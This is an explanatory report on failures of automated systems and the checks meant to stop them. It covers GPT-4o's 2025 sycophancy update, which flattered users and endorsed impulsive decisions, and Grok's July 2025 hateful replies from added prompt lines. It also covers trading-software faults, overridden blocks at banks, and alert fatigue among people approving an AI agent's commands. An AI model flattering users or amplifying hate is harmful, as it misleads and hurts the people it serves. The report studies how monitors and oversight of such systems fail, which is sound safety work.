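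This design would have suited OpenAI's night shift. An alert alone would have gone unanswered until morning, whereas Toyota's procedure stops production if nobody comes. A mistaken pull of the cord would have done little harm, because the researchers could have resumed the run from a saved copy. They could also have required complaints from two or three labellers before a stop. In runs that collected labels throughout, the program already paused whenever labels fell behind schedule. Labellers could therefore have paused such a run by refusing to work, but nobody had set up the program to respond to a complaint.

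The flipped sign did little damage. It wasted a run and presumably made that night's work unpleasant for the labellers, but the model never reached the public, unlike the two faulty systems described next.

### GPT-4o, April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model, that made it sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a change in the weighting of its reward signals, not in their direction. OpenAI trains its models on a mixture of signals, such as correctness, helpfulness and safety, and this update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

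A small change in how reward signals are weighted can make training favour flattery, even when every signal has the right sign. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the primary signal scores a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' clicks score them 0.4 and 0.9. On the primary signal alone, the frank answer scores higher. If clicks get 30% of the weight, the frank answer scores 0.68 and the flattering one 0.69.

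Before release, the update generally looked good in OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared questions. It also looked good in A/B tests, which give the new model to a small number of users and compare their reactions with those of other users. But those reactions include thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, the same kind of data that had just been added to the reward. A model trained to earn thumbs-up clicks will tend to do well on a test that counts them, so the A/B tests were not an independent check.

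Some of OpenAI's expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not name sycophancy, and no test in the release process measured it, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. OpenAI weighed the testers' concerns against good metrics and released the model. The software developer Willison (2025) considered this decision the biggest mistake of the episode. OpenAI also called it "the wrong call" and promised to let qualitative concerns block future releases even when the metrics look good.

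The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI knew something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions for every conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours because it wanted to keep the service stable and avoid new faults. Chief executive Sam Altman announced on Tuesday 29 April that free users had the old model back and that paying users would follow that day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025). The first mitigation came roughly three days after the rollout began, and the full repair came after about five.

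The two-step response was sensible. A new instruction takes effect quickly but does not change the model's training, so it can limit the harm while engineers replace the model, which takes longer. Rolling back was also safer for OpenAI than for Knight, because OpenAI was returning to a model that had been in public use only days before.

OpenAI was watching user feedback that weekend, and VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) reports that the reversal followed widespread complaints. A more direct monitor, which could have detected the problem before release, would have presented a fixed set of bad plans to the old and new models and compared how often each approved of them. It is hard to estimate how much harm this would have prevented. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the rollback, puts ChatGPT's audience at 500 million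 people a week but gives no figure for how many received bad advice or acted on it.

### Grok, July 2025

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, replies publicly on the social network X to anyone who tags its account. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that on 8 July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler".

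xAI's explanation, which the web page *Groks instructies* reproduces, is that the language model itself had not changed. At about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July, an update to code upstream of the bot appended a set of retired instructions to its prompt, much as Knight's reused flag had reactivated old code. By removing instructions and observing the effect, xAI's engineers traced the behaviour to three lines. One described the bot as unafraid to offend the politically correct. The other two told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering and to reply like a human, keeping things engaging. Together they led the bot to put engagement above its other values and to echo whatever hatred was already in a thread.

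xAI noticed the replies on the morning of 8 July and switched the bot off at about 3:13 pm, so the faulty version ran for just over 16 hours. (Engadget places the shutdown in the evening, which fits if it was using New York time.) Even if "morning" meant a minute before noon, the bot went on posting for more than three hours after xAI knew something was wrong. Knight's staff had likewise searched for their fault while the router kept trading. xAI could have paused the public account first, since the stop, when it came, affected none of its other services.

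A simple check could have prevented the first faulty reply. The program that assembles the prompt would compare the prompt's fixed instructions, character by character, with an approved copy that the upstream code cannot alter, and would send nothing to the model if they differed. The check would not have to judge what counts as hate speech. It would also silence the bot whenever someone made a legitimate change and forgot to register it, but a temporary silence would do little harm.

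xAI had already promised something similar. After a May incident in which Grok engaged in Holocaust denial, the company blamed an unauthorized modification and undertook to prevent anyone from changing the prompts without review. A group of American lawmakers asked in July which checks it had actually introduced (Office of Senator Hickenlooper's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025)). A review of edits to the prompt might have missed the July fault anyway, because the offending text was old and the change was in the code that added it. The comparison has to use the finished prompt.

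The upstream update may not have been the whole cause. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, points to an earlier change, over the 4 July weekend, when xAI updated its published instructions to tell Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims. The Daily Dot found users sharing strange replies that dated back to 5 July, two days before the update that xAI blames. If the new instruction contributed, the gate would not have caught that part of the problem, because xAI had approved the wording. Catching it would have required testing Grok's replies.

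### Who noticed, and who could stop it

| Case | Where the fault arose | What happened to the objective | Who was first in a position to notice | Time until the stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | Training | Reversed | Labellers, probably | No stop; the run finished |
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Training, then public use | Weighting distorted | Expert testers, before release | About 3 days to the prompt change, 5 to full rollback |
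| Grok, July 2025 | Public use | Retired instructions added | X users and xAI staff | About 16 hours |

All three systems stayed fluent, and neither company mentions an automatic check that detected the problem. People noticed by reading the text, as they did with most of the failures in Wu's personal assistant. The delay came largely from how little those people could do about what they saw. OpenAI's labellers could only choose among four texts, its expert testers could express unease but not delay a release, and users of X could complain about Grok but had to wait for xAI to act.

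The kind of fault also determines how demanding a test has to be. A reversed preference score gets every clear comparison wrong, so comparing one cheerful sentence with one obscene sentence is enough to expose it. Reweighting like GPT-4o's changes the ranking only where the honest answer and the pleasing answer differ. A test of a thousand mathematics questions could miss it, because the correct answer is usually also the one that pleases the user.

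## AXA Rosenberg and Two Sigma: errors that stayed inside the limits

Users noticed GPT-4o's distorted weighting within days because they could read its replies. At the Californian fund manager AXA Rosenberg, a comparable fault in the software that chose investments lasted from April 2007 until the autumn of 2009 and cost clients about $217 million. At Two Sigma, a New York firm that also invests using computer models, unauthorised changes to approved models cost some clients at least $165 million. Regulators describe no oversized orders or strange prices in either case, so the limits that Knight lacked would probably not have blocked any orders.

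### How an optimiser lost sight of risk

AXA Rosenberg's software made investment decisions largely without human involvement. The SEC's *In the Matter of AXA Rosenberg Group LLC* (2011), a settlement in which the firm neither admitted nor denied the findings, describes three components. One rated companies by their earnings and valuation. A risk model estimated the risks specific to each company, such as a factory fire, and the "common factor" risks that affect many companies at once, such as a slump in one industry. An optimiser balanced the ratings against the risks and recommended a portfolio for each client.

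Optimisers of this kind go back to the economist Harry Markowitz. According to MSCI's *USE4 Methodology Notes* (2011), he looked for the portfolio with the highest expected return at a given level of risk, measured by the standard deviation of its returns (roughly, how far they typically stray from their average). A share's relevant risk is the risk it adds to the whole portfolio. Oil shares tend to fall together, so a second oil share adds more risk than an equally volatile food share.

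Some parts of AXA Rosenberg's risk model reported decimals and others percentages. Because of a coding error, the optimiser didn't convert the decimals to percentages, so common factor risks lost most of their weight. For example, it would read a 20% risk, reported as 0.20, as 0.2%. The optimiser still optimised for high returns at low risk, but its objective was corrupted because it hardly counted common factor risks.

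A toy optimiser with two shares shows the effect. An oil share should return 7% a year and a food share 6%. Each has a specific risk of 10%, the oil share also has an industry risk of 20%, and the three risks are independent. If *w* is the fraction of the money in oil, the optimiser chooses the *w* that maximises

7*w* + 6(1 − *w*) − 0.01 × [10²*w*² + 10²(1 − *w*)² + 20²*w*²]

The first two terms are the expected return. The square brackets hold the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, and the 0.01 sets how much return the client would give up to avoid it. The best *w* is 0.25. If the optimiser reads the industry risk as 0.2 instead of 20, the last term falls almost to zero and the best *w* becomes 0.75.

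| | Correct optimiser | Faulty optimiser |
|---|---|---|
| Money in oil | 25% | 75% |
| Expected return | 6.25% | 6.75% |
| Risk as the optimiser calculates it | 9.4% | 7.9% |
| Actual risk | 9.4% | 17.0% |

By its own figures, the faulty optimiser has found a better portfolio, with more return and less risk.

The trades that lead there are unremarkable. A £10 million fund that goes from 25% to 75% oil must move £5 million into oil. In trades of £50,000 spread over 25 days, that is four purchases and four sales a day, all at the market price. The fund buys exactly what the optimiser orders, so the order-conservation invariant that would have stopped Knight's router holds throughout. A rule that oil may not exceed half the portfolio would trip on the thirteenth day, but a milder fault that settled at 45% oil would never trip it.

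### Discovery and concealment

Two programmers at the firm's research affiliate wrote the faulty code that connected a new risk model to the optimiser. Nobody independently checked their work, and simulations before the launch in April 2007 did not reveal the error. It surfaced 26 months later, in June 2009, when an employee working on the next risk model compared it with the existing one and got unexpected results.

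The employee explained the error to colleagues that month and urged them to fix it immediately. Barr Rosenberg, the firm's co-founder and chairman, had written the original program, and he refused. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Barr M. Rosenberg* (2011), he told the staff to keep quiet, not to inform the chief investment officer, and to delay the fix until the new risk model was ready.

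Clients had already complained that their portfolios were performing badly and held too much in certain industries, and a team in London had been testing the model in response since at least early 2009. By August the team was close to finding the error, and in early September colleagues admitted to it. The firm repaired its American portfolios that month and the others by early November, although some members of the committee that approved the change did not know it was a repair. In October Rosenberg told the board that he was "not aware of significant" mistakes. The chief executive learned of the error in late November. The firm told the SEC on 31 March 2010, the day examiners arrived at its offices, and told clients on 15 April.

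The loss figure of $216,806,864 across 608 of 1,421 portfolios is an estimate. Consultants worked out how much extra exposure each account might have had each month, what that exposure would have earned or lost, and how the difference would have compounded. The loss averages about $357,000 per affected portfolio over roughly two and a half years that included the 2008 crash, which helps explain why nobody traced it sooner. The firm repaid the money and paid a $25 million penalty. Rosenberg paid $2.5 million and agreed to be barred from the industry. SEC (2012) describes these as the first enforcement actions arising from errors in a quantitative investment model.

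The consultants' estimate of the loss covers the whole life of the error, and the SEC gives no separate figure for the months of concealment. Its press release, SEC (2011), could still be read as blaming the late disclosure for the entire loss.

The firm's escalation rule required staff to report a breakdown in risk controls to top management if it had cost $25,000 or might cost $100,000. The error far exceeded both thresholds, but the staff made only rudimentary estimates of its effect, and Rosenberg, the chairman, had told them to say nothing. An alert from a runtime check could also have been kept quiet if it had reached only that team, so it would have needed to go to someone who did not answer to him.

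### Two Sigma's altered parameters

At Two Sigma the problem was in the models' parameters, the stored numbers that determine how a model turns data into a forecast. The firm reviewed models before using them to trade, but modellers could later change some of the parameters in a database without anyone else's approval. According to the SEC's January 2025 settlement with Two Sigma, employees had recognised weaknesses in the models by March 2019, but the firm did not address them until August 2023.

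The SEC's *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025) alleges that one modeller, Jian Wu, exploited this access from November 2021 to alter at least fourteen models so that they effectively copied the forecasts of other Two Sigma models, while presenting them as original. *Quant At Investment Management Firm Charged With Securities And Wire Fraud*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, alleges that Wu received about $23 million for one year as a result, and made further changes to hide the first ones after the firm found out. No court has tested these claims. Prosecutors described Wu as a fugitive when they announced the charges, and ThinkAdvisor's *Ex-Two Sigma Quant Charged With Fraud by Federal Prosecutors* (2025) reports a court petition in which Wu denied responsibility for the losses.

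When one model copies another's forecast, that forecast gets too much weight, even if it is a good one. Suppose a fund averages four models, which predict that a share will change by +2%, −1%, 0% and −1%. The average is zero, so the fund does nothing. If the fourth model copies the first, the average becomes +0.75% and the fund buys. A check on the size of each forecast would not catch the error, because a sound model also forecast +2%.

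The SEC alleges that the changes made Two Sigma trade in amounts, concentrations and frequencies that it had not intended. They harmed certain clients by at least $165 million, and the firm repaid those clients. Other funds gained, including some in which Two Sigma's own employees invest, according to West Side Spirit's *UES Finance Executive, Now a Fugitive, Indicted for Massive Hedge Fund Fraud* (2025). A monitor that tracked only the firm's total profit would have offset the losses with these gains. Even a separate loss limit for each fund would have missed the funds that gained, although their trades had also departed from the intended strategy.

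### Three checks and how long they need

| Check | AXA Rosenberg | Two Sigma |
|---|---|---|
| Recompute a sample of decisions with separate code | First portfolio recomputed | First altered forecast recomputed, if the check uses approved parameters |
| Compare realised with predicted risk | A month to several years | Probably months, if at all |
| Compare a fingerprint of live parameters with the approved one | Would miss it | Before the next trading session |

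**Recomputation** uses a second program to calculate, from the same inputs, what the decision should have been. In the toy example one run is enough, because 25% and 75% are too far apart to confuse. The second programmer must write the unit conversion from scratch, because a shared routine would reproduce the error. AXA Rosenberg's employee found the fault in much the same way, when two versions did not match. Few others could have found it, because only a small group around Rosenberg had full access to the code.

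A second optimiser takes a lot of work to build, and the check needs some tolerance because two correct optimisers may differ slightly. An easier test is to run a copy of the live optimiser twice, doubling the oil industry's risk the second time. The correct version cuts its oil holding from 25% to about 8%, while the faulty one stays at 75%. The test takes minutes and doesn't require knowing the right portfolio in advance.

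At Two Sigma, recomputing the forecast would have revealed the alteration only if the check used the parameters that the firm had approved. A second program that read the parameters from the live database would have calculated the same altered forecast.

Qontigo's *How to Evaluate a Risk Model* (2020) describes the bias statistic, the usual measure of realised against predicted risk. An analyst divides each period's return by the risk predicted for that period, then takes the standard deviation of the results. Accurate predictions give a value near 1, and a higher value means the model underestimated risk. For the toy fault, dividing the realised risk of 17.0 by the predicted 7.9 gives about 2.1.

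The statistic varies by chance, so the documentation of factor-pricing-model-risk-model, a software package for such models, gives 95% bounds of 1 ± √(2/*T*) for *T* periods, assuming normally distributed returns. For 20 trading days the upper bound is 1.32, so a month of daily returns would almost certainly expose the toy fault. If actual risk were 10% above the prediction, it would take about 200 trading days for the statistic to have an even chance of crossing the bound. If it were 5% above, it would take about 800 trading days, or more than three years. The SEC's orders do not give the size of the gap at AXA Rosenberg.

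Even a clear excess would have been open to argument. Qontigo warns that optimised portfolios often turn out riskier than predicted without any fault, so 1 is the wrong baseline for them. Market volatility in 2008 offered another possible explanation, and AXA Rosenberg told clients that it explained their poor returns even after the firm had found the error.

The monitor also has to use the optimiser's own risk prediction, because AXA Rosenberg's optimiser misread the figures that the risk model sent it. In the toy version, the risk model predicts 17% and the observed risk is about 17%, so a monitor using that prediction would pass the portfolio. The optimiser's prediction of 7.9% would reveal the error. A better check compares the two predictions directly, since both components should assign the same risk to the same portfolio. This check fails on the first day and needs no market data.

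The gate that would have protected Grok's prompt, by comparing it with an approved copy, also works for a model's parameters. A cryptographic hash makes the comparison quick. It is a short string computed from a file, and it changes completely if even one digit in the file changes. Before each trading session, the gate compares the live parameters' hash with an approved one that the modellers cannot alter. This would have limited Two Sigma's losses to trades made between an alteration and the next comparison. Models that re-estimate some numbers every night would trip the gate every morning, so the hash should cover only the parameters meant to stay fixed, and the gate should check that the rest are within permitted ranges.

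A matching fingerprint shows only that nothing has changed since approval. AXA Rosenberg put the faulty code into use itself, so the fingerprint would have matched. Prosecutors also allege that Jian Wu tested models on data that misrepresented how they would perform, and a fingerprint taken after a misleading test would match the bad version. A monitor could still have compared each supposedly original model's daily forecasts with those of the other models. With forecasts for a thousand shares, near-copies would stand out within a day or so.

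Fingerprints transfer most easily to AI agents, because an operator can hash the model file, the standing instructions and the list of tools. Recomputation works where a task has a definite answer, such as finding the cheapest of ten quotes, but not for replies to customers, because two good replies may be worded very differently. Comparing results with predictions requires the agent to commit to a number beforehand, such as the cost of a job. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which replaced guidance from 2011 for American banks, explicitly excludes generative and agentic AI, according to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* (2026).

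### Ten million dollars a minute, seven million a month

Knight lost about $10 million a minute, and an enforced position limit would have tripped in about a second. If AXA Rosenberg's clients' losses were spread evenly over time and across the affected portfolios, they came to about $7 million a month in total, or $12,000 a month per portfolio. Any loss limit low enough to catch losses that small would also trip on ordinary market movements, and staff would soon raise it or ignore it.

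The slow pace does leave time for thorough checks. A check on Knight's router had to clear every order in a fraction of a second, whereas AXA Rosenberg could have recomputed a few portfolios overnight. Recomputing them only every three months would still have limited the loss to about $22 million, assuming the same steady pace. As at Knight, a stop would have left the unwanted shares in place, and AXA Rosenberg would have needed a corrected optimiser to work out which ones to sell.

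## Goldman Sachs and Citigroup: blocks that staff overrode

The losses at AXA Rosenberg and Two Sigma grew without tripping a limit. Badly wrong orders at Goldman Sachs in 2013 and Citigroup in 2022 did trip automatic checks, but staff lifted or dismissed those checks. Goldman lost $38 million and Citigroup $48 million.

An employee at Goldman misconfigured a router, and a trader at Citigroup typed a number into the wrong box. Neither bank's software had an inverted or corrupted objective, but the cases are relevant because the cause of a fault makes little difference once a check has tripped and a person has to decide whether to believe it. Regulators documented that decision at both banks in unusual detail.

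### Goldman Sachs, 20 August 2013

Goldman traded stock options, contracts that give the right to buy or sell shares (usually 100 per contract) at a set price. SEC Actions' *SEC Sanctions Goldman Based on Market Access Rule* explains that a matching engine inside the bank held provisional orders, called axes, and tried to match them with customer orders. An axe had to stay inside the engine until the engine paired it with a customer order.

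The day before the incident, Goldman switched to new software. According to the findings quoted in National Law Review's *Bridging the Week* (2015), the employee who configured it did not "fully understand" how option orders would flow through it, and nobody adequately reviewed his work. The next morning, the router treated axes as live orders and priced them all at $1. It sent about 16,000 orders in less than an hour, all before regular trading began (SEC, 2015). About 1.5 million contracts traded within minutes of the open.

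The prices alone could have exposed the fault. The Star's *Goldman settles SEC charges over 2013 trading incident* (2015) puts the potential loss at $500 million, or about $333 a contract. That is $3.33 a share on orders priced at $1. Goldman checked prices, but it allowed a much wider range before the market opened than during the day. The SEC found that limits like the daytime ones would have stopped thousands of the orders.

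Goldman also had circuit breakers that shut off outgoing option orders when messages went out too quickly. They tripped before the market opened and before the bank had lost anything. An employee in Mission Control, the unit that monitored the trading systems, repeatedly lifted them until two minutes after the open. The Star reports that he believed he had the authority to do this and that nobody objected. He had not asked the option traders, and nobody had told Mission Control about the new software, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Goldman Sachs Pays Fine for Roiling Options Market in 2013* (2015).

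That makes his decision easier to understand, because a high message count can come from a busy morning as well as a faulty router, and he did not know that the software had just changed. But each new trip was further evidence that something was wrong, and if he had looked at a handful of the orders, he would have seen that they were all priced at $1.

Goldman paid $7 million for breaking the SEC's market access rule, without admitting or denying the findings. The policy on lifting the breakers had not reached everyone responsible for them, and the software let one person lift them alone, so in practice they were soft blocks. The bank could perhaps have argued, as National Law Review's columnist thought, that its policies were reasonable and that a few employees had strayed from them.

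Leaving the breakers in place would not have been enough, because orders already at the exchanges would have stayed there until Goldman withdrew them. Goldman did stop creating orders before the open and began cancelling the ones it had sent, but it ran out of time. (A limit on message rates should exempt cancellations. Otherwise staff have to lift the block in order to clean up.)

The exchanges spared Goldman about 92% of its potential loss by cancelling many of the trades and adjusting the prices of others under their rules on clearly erroneous trades. *Goldman losses from options glitch in tens of millions* (2013), a news report carried by Better Markets, says that the New York Stock Exchange cancelled roughly 80% of the erroneous contracts on its two options platforms. Knight had asked for similar relief a year earlier and mostly did not get it, and an AI agent's operator usually has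 nobody to ask for such relief.

### Citigroup, 2 May 2022

On a British bank holiday, a trader at Citigroup in London wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to hedge part of a client's trade. The order system accepted either a dollar value or a quantity of index units. The trader typed 58 million into the quantity box. At about $7,684 a unit, that created a basket of 349 stocks worth $444 billion.

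The trader did check the size. One field on the screen normally multiplied the quantity by the index price, but the price feed was down and the system substituted −1, so the field showed −58,000,000. That looked right to a trader expecting 58 million, but the field was only repeating the input and was no longer an independent check. Other fields showed the true value, but the trader did not look at them.

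At 08:56 a pop-up listed 711 warnings. Only 18 were visible, and reading the rest would have taken another 39 screens. The Prudential Regulation Authority counts 65 of the warnings as hard blocks and the rest as soft. A soft limit of $100 million on the whole basket should have produced the most useful warning, but the system could not calculate the total without a price. The resulting message, at the bottom of the list, was only that the total value "cannot be found". A check that cannot calculate the quantity it limits should refuse the order, because a missing number is not evidence that the order is safe.

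The pop-up offered two buttons, "Cancel all" and "Override soft warnings". The trader clicked the override without scrolling down. A final box then showed the correct value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the other British regulator that fined Citigroup, traced what happened to the $444 billion:

| Control | Response | Approximate value stopped |
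|---|---|---|
| Hard blocks on single stocks | Refused 58 orders | $248 billion |
| Soft blocks and final confirmation | Trader clicked through | None |
| Entry checks in the trading system | Refused 7 orders | $7 billion |
| Automatic suspensions during trading | Halted 242 orders | $163 billion |
| Two monitoring teams | Did not alert the trader | None |
| Trader's own cancellation | Withdrew what was left | $24.6 billion |

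The remaining $1.4 billion had been sold. Automatic refusals and suspensions thus stopped about 94% of the basket. The trading algorithm, which received $189 billion of orders, also limited the damage because it was designed to spread the sales over the day.

The team that normally monitored such orders was on scheduled leave. Eight minutes before the pop-up appeared, it had handed over to a desk that usually looked after external clients. Within six seconds that desk received 284 alerts, each about an order above $25 million, and escalated none. When European markets fell, its staff telephoned other trading desks and read the newswires to find out why. A second team's software had filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts. That team emailed the covering desk at 09:31, twenty minutes after the trader had cancelled the orders, and followed up four hours later when nobody replied.

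The trader found the error at 09:07 while checking whether a colleague had booked the client's trade. The risk system should have shown a long position of $1.075 billion but showed a short position of $800 million that was growing quickly. Cancelling took several attempts and succeeded at 09:10:30. At the average pace of about $100 million a minute, those three and a half minutes added roughly $350 million of sales. By then a broad index of European shares had briefly dropped by just over 4%. The two regulators fined Citigroup £61.6 million in total.

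Citigroup's New York desk had applied a hard block to the total value of a basket since 2013. By 2022 the limit was $4 billion, which would have stopped the London order before any shares were sold. London, like Knight, had no enforced limit on the total. It instead limited each stock to $2 billion, and the stocks in the erroneous basket averaged $1.3 billion.

The hard blocks that did trip should have stopped the whole basket. An order for more than $2 billion of one company's shares, in a basket meant to total $58 million, shows that the entire basket is wrong. But the system removed the 58 blocked orders and let the trader send the other 291.

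### Why people dismiss warnings

In November 2020 a trader on the same desk had closed the pop-up and sent a basket with the wrong price limits. The trader later explained that the pop-up appeared often because of problems with market data and price limits. Three months before that incident, internal auditors had found that nobody monitored whether European traders' overrides were appropriate.

*Alert fatigue* is the tendency to dismiss warnings because most earlier ones were wrong or useless. Even a good check can cause it if faults are rare. Suppose one order in 10,000 is faulty, and a check flags 99% of faulty orders and 1% of sound ones. In a million orders, it will give 99 correct warnings and 9,999 false ones. Someone who dismisses every warning will be right 99% of the time but will let through all 99 faulty orders that the check flagged.

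Hospitals and clinics have measured how often staff override alerts more thoroughly than banks have. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) analysed three and a half years of records from 112 primary-care clinicians in and around New York. The clinicians accepted roughly a fifth of the 1.27 million reminders about recommended care that their software showed them, and fewer than 1% of the 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. The likelihood of accepting a reminder was 30% lower with each additional reminder per visit, and 10% lower with each five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient.

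The number of patients a clinician saw made no measurable difference, and responses to six newly introduced reminders did not decline over the following months. The study only observed clinicians, so it cannot prove that extra alerts caused the dismissals, but it suggests that crowding and repetition matter more than long exposure to alerts. Citigroup's pop-up was extremely crowded and repetitive, with hundreds of near-identical lines in one box.

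People who supervise AI agents show a similar pattern. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can ask its user for permission before running a command. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands are harmless, so that rate alone is weak evidence. But in a test with deliberately dangerous commands, Anthropic's testers blocked only 143 of 1,053, or 13.6%, the software blog Hyrax reports. They caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier, a program that judges each command, blocked 89%, and its rate did not fall as sessions went on.

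Anthropic was testing its own product and had a commercial reason to prefer fewer interruptions. A classifier could also reach 89% by refusing nearly everything, so false alarms matter too, although Anthropic found that its classifier matched or beat manual review on every measure tested. These concerns don't as easily explain the decline in human attention over a session. Users also reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes, but only 3% of its individual requests. A plan gives users more to disagree with than a routine command does, so people may still read carefully when there are few decisions and each one obviously matters.

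### When staff need discretion

Staff arguably need to be able to override checks, because false trips also do harm. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (2025), a review of 69 medical studies, found mostly beneficial effects. But it describes one alert, close to a hard block, that was meant to stop doctors ordering a blood thinner together with a certain antibiotic and delayed urgent treatment for four patients. Many overrides are also sensible. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (2025), doctors overrode more than half of the blood-pressure alerts they received, most often because they planned to repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient first.

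The strength of this reply depends on the two costs. Let *p* be the probability that a warning is right, *L* the loss if someone overrides a correct warning, and *C* the cost of holding up a sound action. Stopping is cheaper on average when

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*)

If prices had moved 0.1% against Citigroup's intended $58 million basket during a ten-minute pause, the delay would have cost $58,000. Pausing to avoid a possible $48 million loss is worthwhile at that cost if even one warning in 830 is right. If the mistake would cost only $100,000, more than a third of the warnings must be right for the same pause to be worthwhile. Large orders therefore justify a hard block, and small ones a soft block. In the hospital, the cost of pausing (*C*) could be as large as the loss from the mistake (*L*), because delay endangered patients.

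Staff discretion also has to add information that the software lacks. The doctors who postponed a prescription had such information about the patient. Goldman's employee knew less than he needed to, and Citigroup's trader knew the intended value but never compared it with the $196 billion on the screen. Citigroup kept a hard block on very large baskets in New York for nine years and copied it to London within two weeks of the incident, which suggests that the block was tolerable in practice.

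### Rules for an override

A hard block should be set above the largest action anyone could plausibly intend. Citigroup's new hard limit of $4 billion is still about 70 times the basket the trader wanted to sell, so an error of $3 billion would pass. It would be reasonable to require a second person's approval for amounts between the soft limit of $100 million and the hard limit.

The second person has to approve actively, because one Goldman employee took silence for consent. They should also check something other than the original warning, such as the client's order. The software has to enforce the rule. Between January 2020 and February 2021, Citigroup's equity derivatives traders changed a limit on the size of their automatic quotes about 985 times without the required approval, which they did not know they needed. They raised the limit in 31 of those cases.

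Systems could also require a reason for each override. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (2026) lists this among the proposed remedies for alert fatigue, but the evidence so far shows only that it is feasible at single sites. People can pick a reason from a menu as automatically as they click "OK". It would be better to ask a question whose answer the system can check. If Citigroup's system had required the trader to spend a few seconds typing the intended total, it could have compared $58 million with $196 billion and refused the order.

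An override should also expire. Citigroup had a control that suspended trading in a stock after its price had moved by 5%. In March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, the bank raised the threshold to 15%, and nobody reviewed the change for more than two years. On the day of the incident, the control suspended only eight orders, and the FCA concluded that the old threshold would have reduced the sales. With an expiry date, the threshold would have returned to 5% unless someone had argued for keeping it at 15%. At Goldman, each override could have covered only the orders that the employee had inspected, and if the control had tripped again within minutes, the decision could have gone to someone more senior.

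In January 2021 Citigroup's staff asked for a control to be removed because it duplicated an earlier one, and a software bug disabled several others too. That May the bank's router sent about 600 orders a second for one stock, and generated more than a million before staff stopped it. The exchange noticed the problem, but Citigroup's monitors received no alert because one of the disabled controls was meant to send it. Staff should therefore send a known bad order through a test system after removing any control, to confirm that the remaining checks still trigger.

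Agent software also has a permanent override. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) describes a setting that turns off every permission request. Users tired of clicking may choose it, even though it is unsafe in most situations. A narrower permission would remove most of the interruptions at less risk. For example, the owner of a purchasing agent could let it buy one type of part from approved suppliers, at up to £110 each, until Friday. The agent would have to ask about anything else, and pause if nobody was available to answer.

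## The SEC market access rule

Knight and Goldman Sachs broke SEC Rule 15c3-5, usually called the market access rule. The SEC adopted it in November 2010, and brokers had to comply from July 2011. Any broker that can send orders directly to an American exchange must automatically test each order before sending it. Knight's router went out of control about a year after the compliance deadline, and Goldman's about two years after it.

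### Naked access

Only registered brokers can be members of an American exchange, so a hedge fund must trade there through a broker, and its orders carry that broker's identifier. By 2010 some brokers let customers send orders under the identifier from their own computers, bypassing the broker's systems. Traders called this "naked" access if nobody filtered the orders on the way. The broker was legally responsible for trades it might not know about and could not stop. According to the SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), the release that accompanied the rule, some brokers simply relied on customers' assurances that the customers had controls.

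Customers liked naked access because it saved time, and because several firms trading under one identifier could reach the exchanges' volume discounts. The release cites an estimate that it made up 38% of American share trading. (One broker gave the SEC a range of 10% to 38%, so nobody seems to have known.)

The SEC illustrated the danger with a program that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If the program malfunctions and nobody notices for two minutes, it will have sent 120,000 orders worth $720 million. In one real accident, in September 2008, erroneous orders from a single firm briefly pushed Google's shares down by as much as 93%.

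Some firms argued that the rule should cover only naked access, but the SEC applied it to all of a broker's orders, including those for its own account. The first enforcement case, against Knight, supports that choice. The faulty orders came from Knight's own router, so a narrower rule would not have covered them.

### Thresholds that count waiting orders

A broker must set a credit threshold for each customer and a capital threshold for its own trading, and must reject any order that would exceed them. The rule doesn't specify amounts for these thresholds. The SEC expects the broker to consider the customer's business, finances and trading patterns, write down its reasons, and keep reviewing the threshold.

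Suppose a broker allows a customer $1 million. The customer has bought $550,000 of shares, has another $300,000 of purchase orders waiting at exchanges, and now sends an order for $200,000. The broker's gate has to add all three:

$550,000 + $300,000 + $200,000 = $1,050,000

The total is above $1 million, so the gate blocks the new order. If the gate had left out the waiting orders, it would have counted $750,000 and let the new order through, and the customer could have ended up $50,000 over the limit. Some firms asked to count only completed trades, but the SEC refused because a fast program can run up a large exposure before anyone has counted the trades.

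Because some trading firms cancel most of their orders, the SEC lets a broker discount waiting orders according to how likely they are to fill. If a customer's orders normally fill one time in ten, the broker could count them at 10% of their value, and a $1 million threshold would admit $10 million of waiting orders. This is reasonable while the customer's program behaves as it has in the past. But a fault could suddenly make the program send $10 million of orders priced to fill immediately, and all of them might reach the exchange before the first report of a trade came back.

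A broker may also divide a threshold among exchanges. With five exchanges, each gets $200,000 of the $1 million, and the broker cannot move one exchange's unused share to another. This leaves some of the customer's credit unused, but each exchange's check can run without data from the other four.

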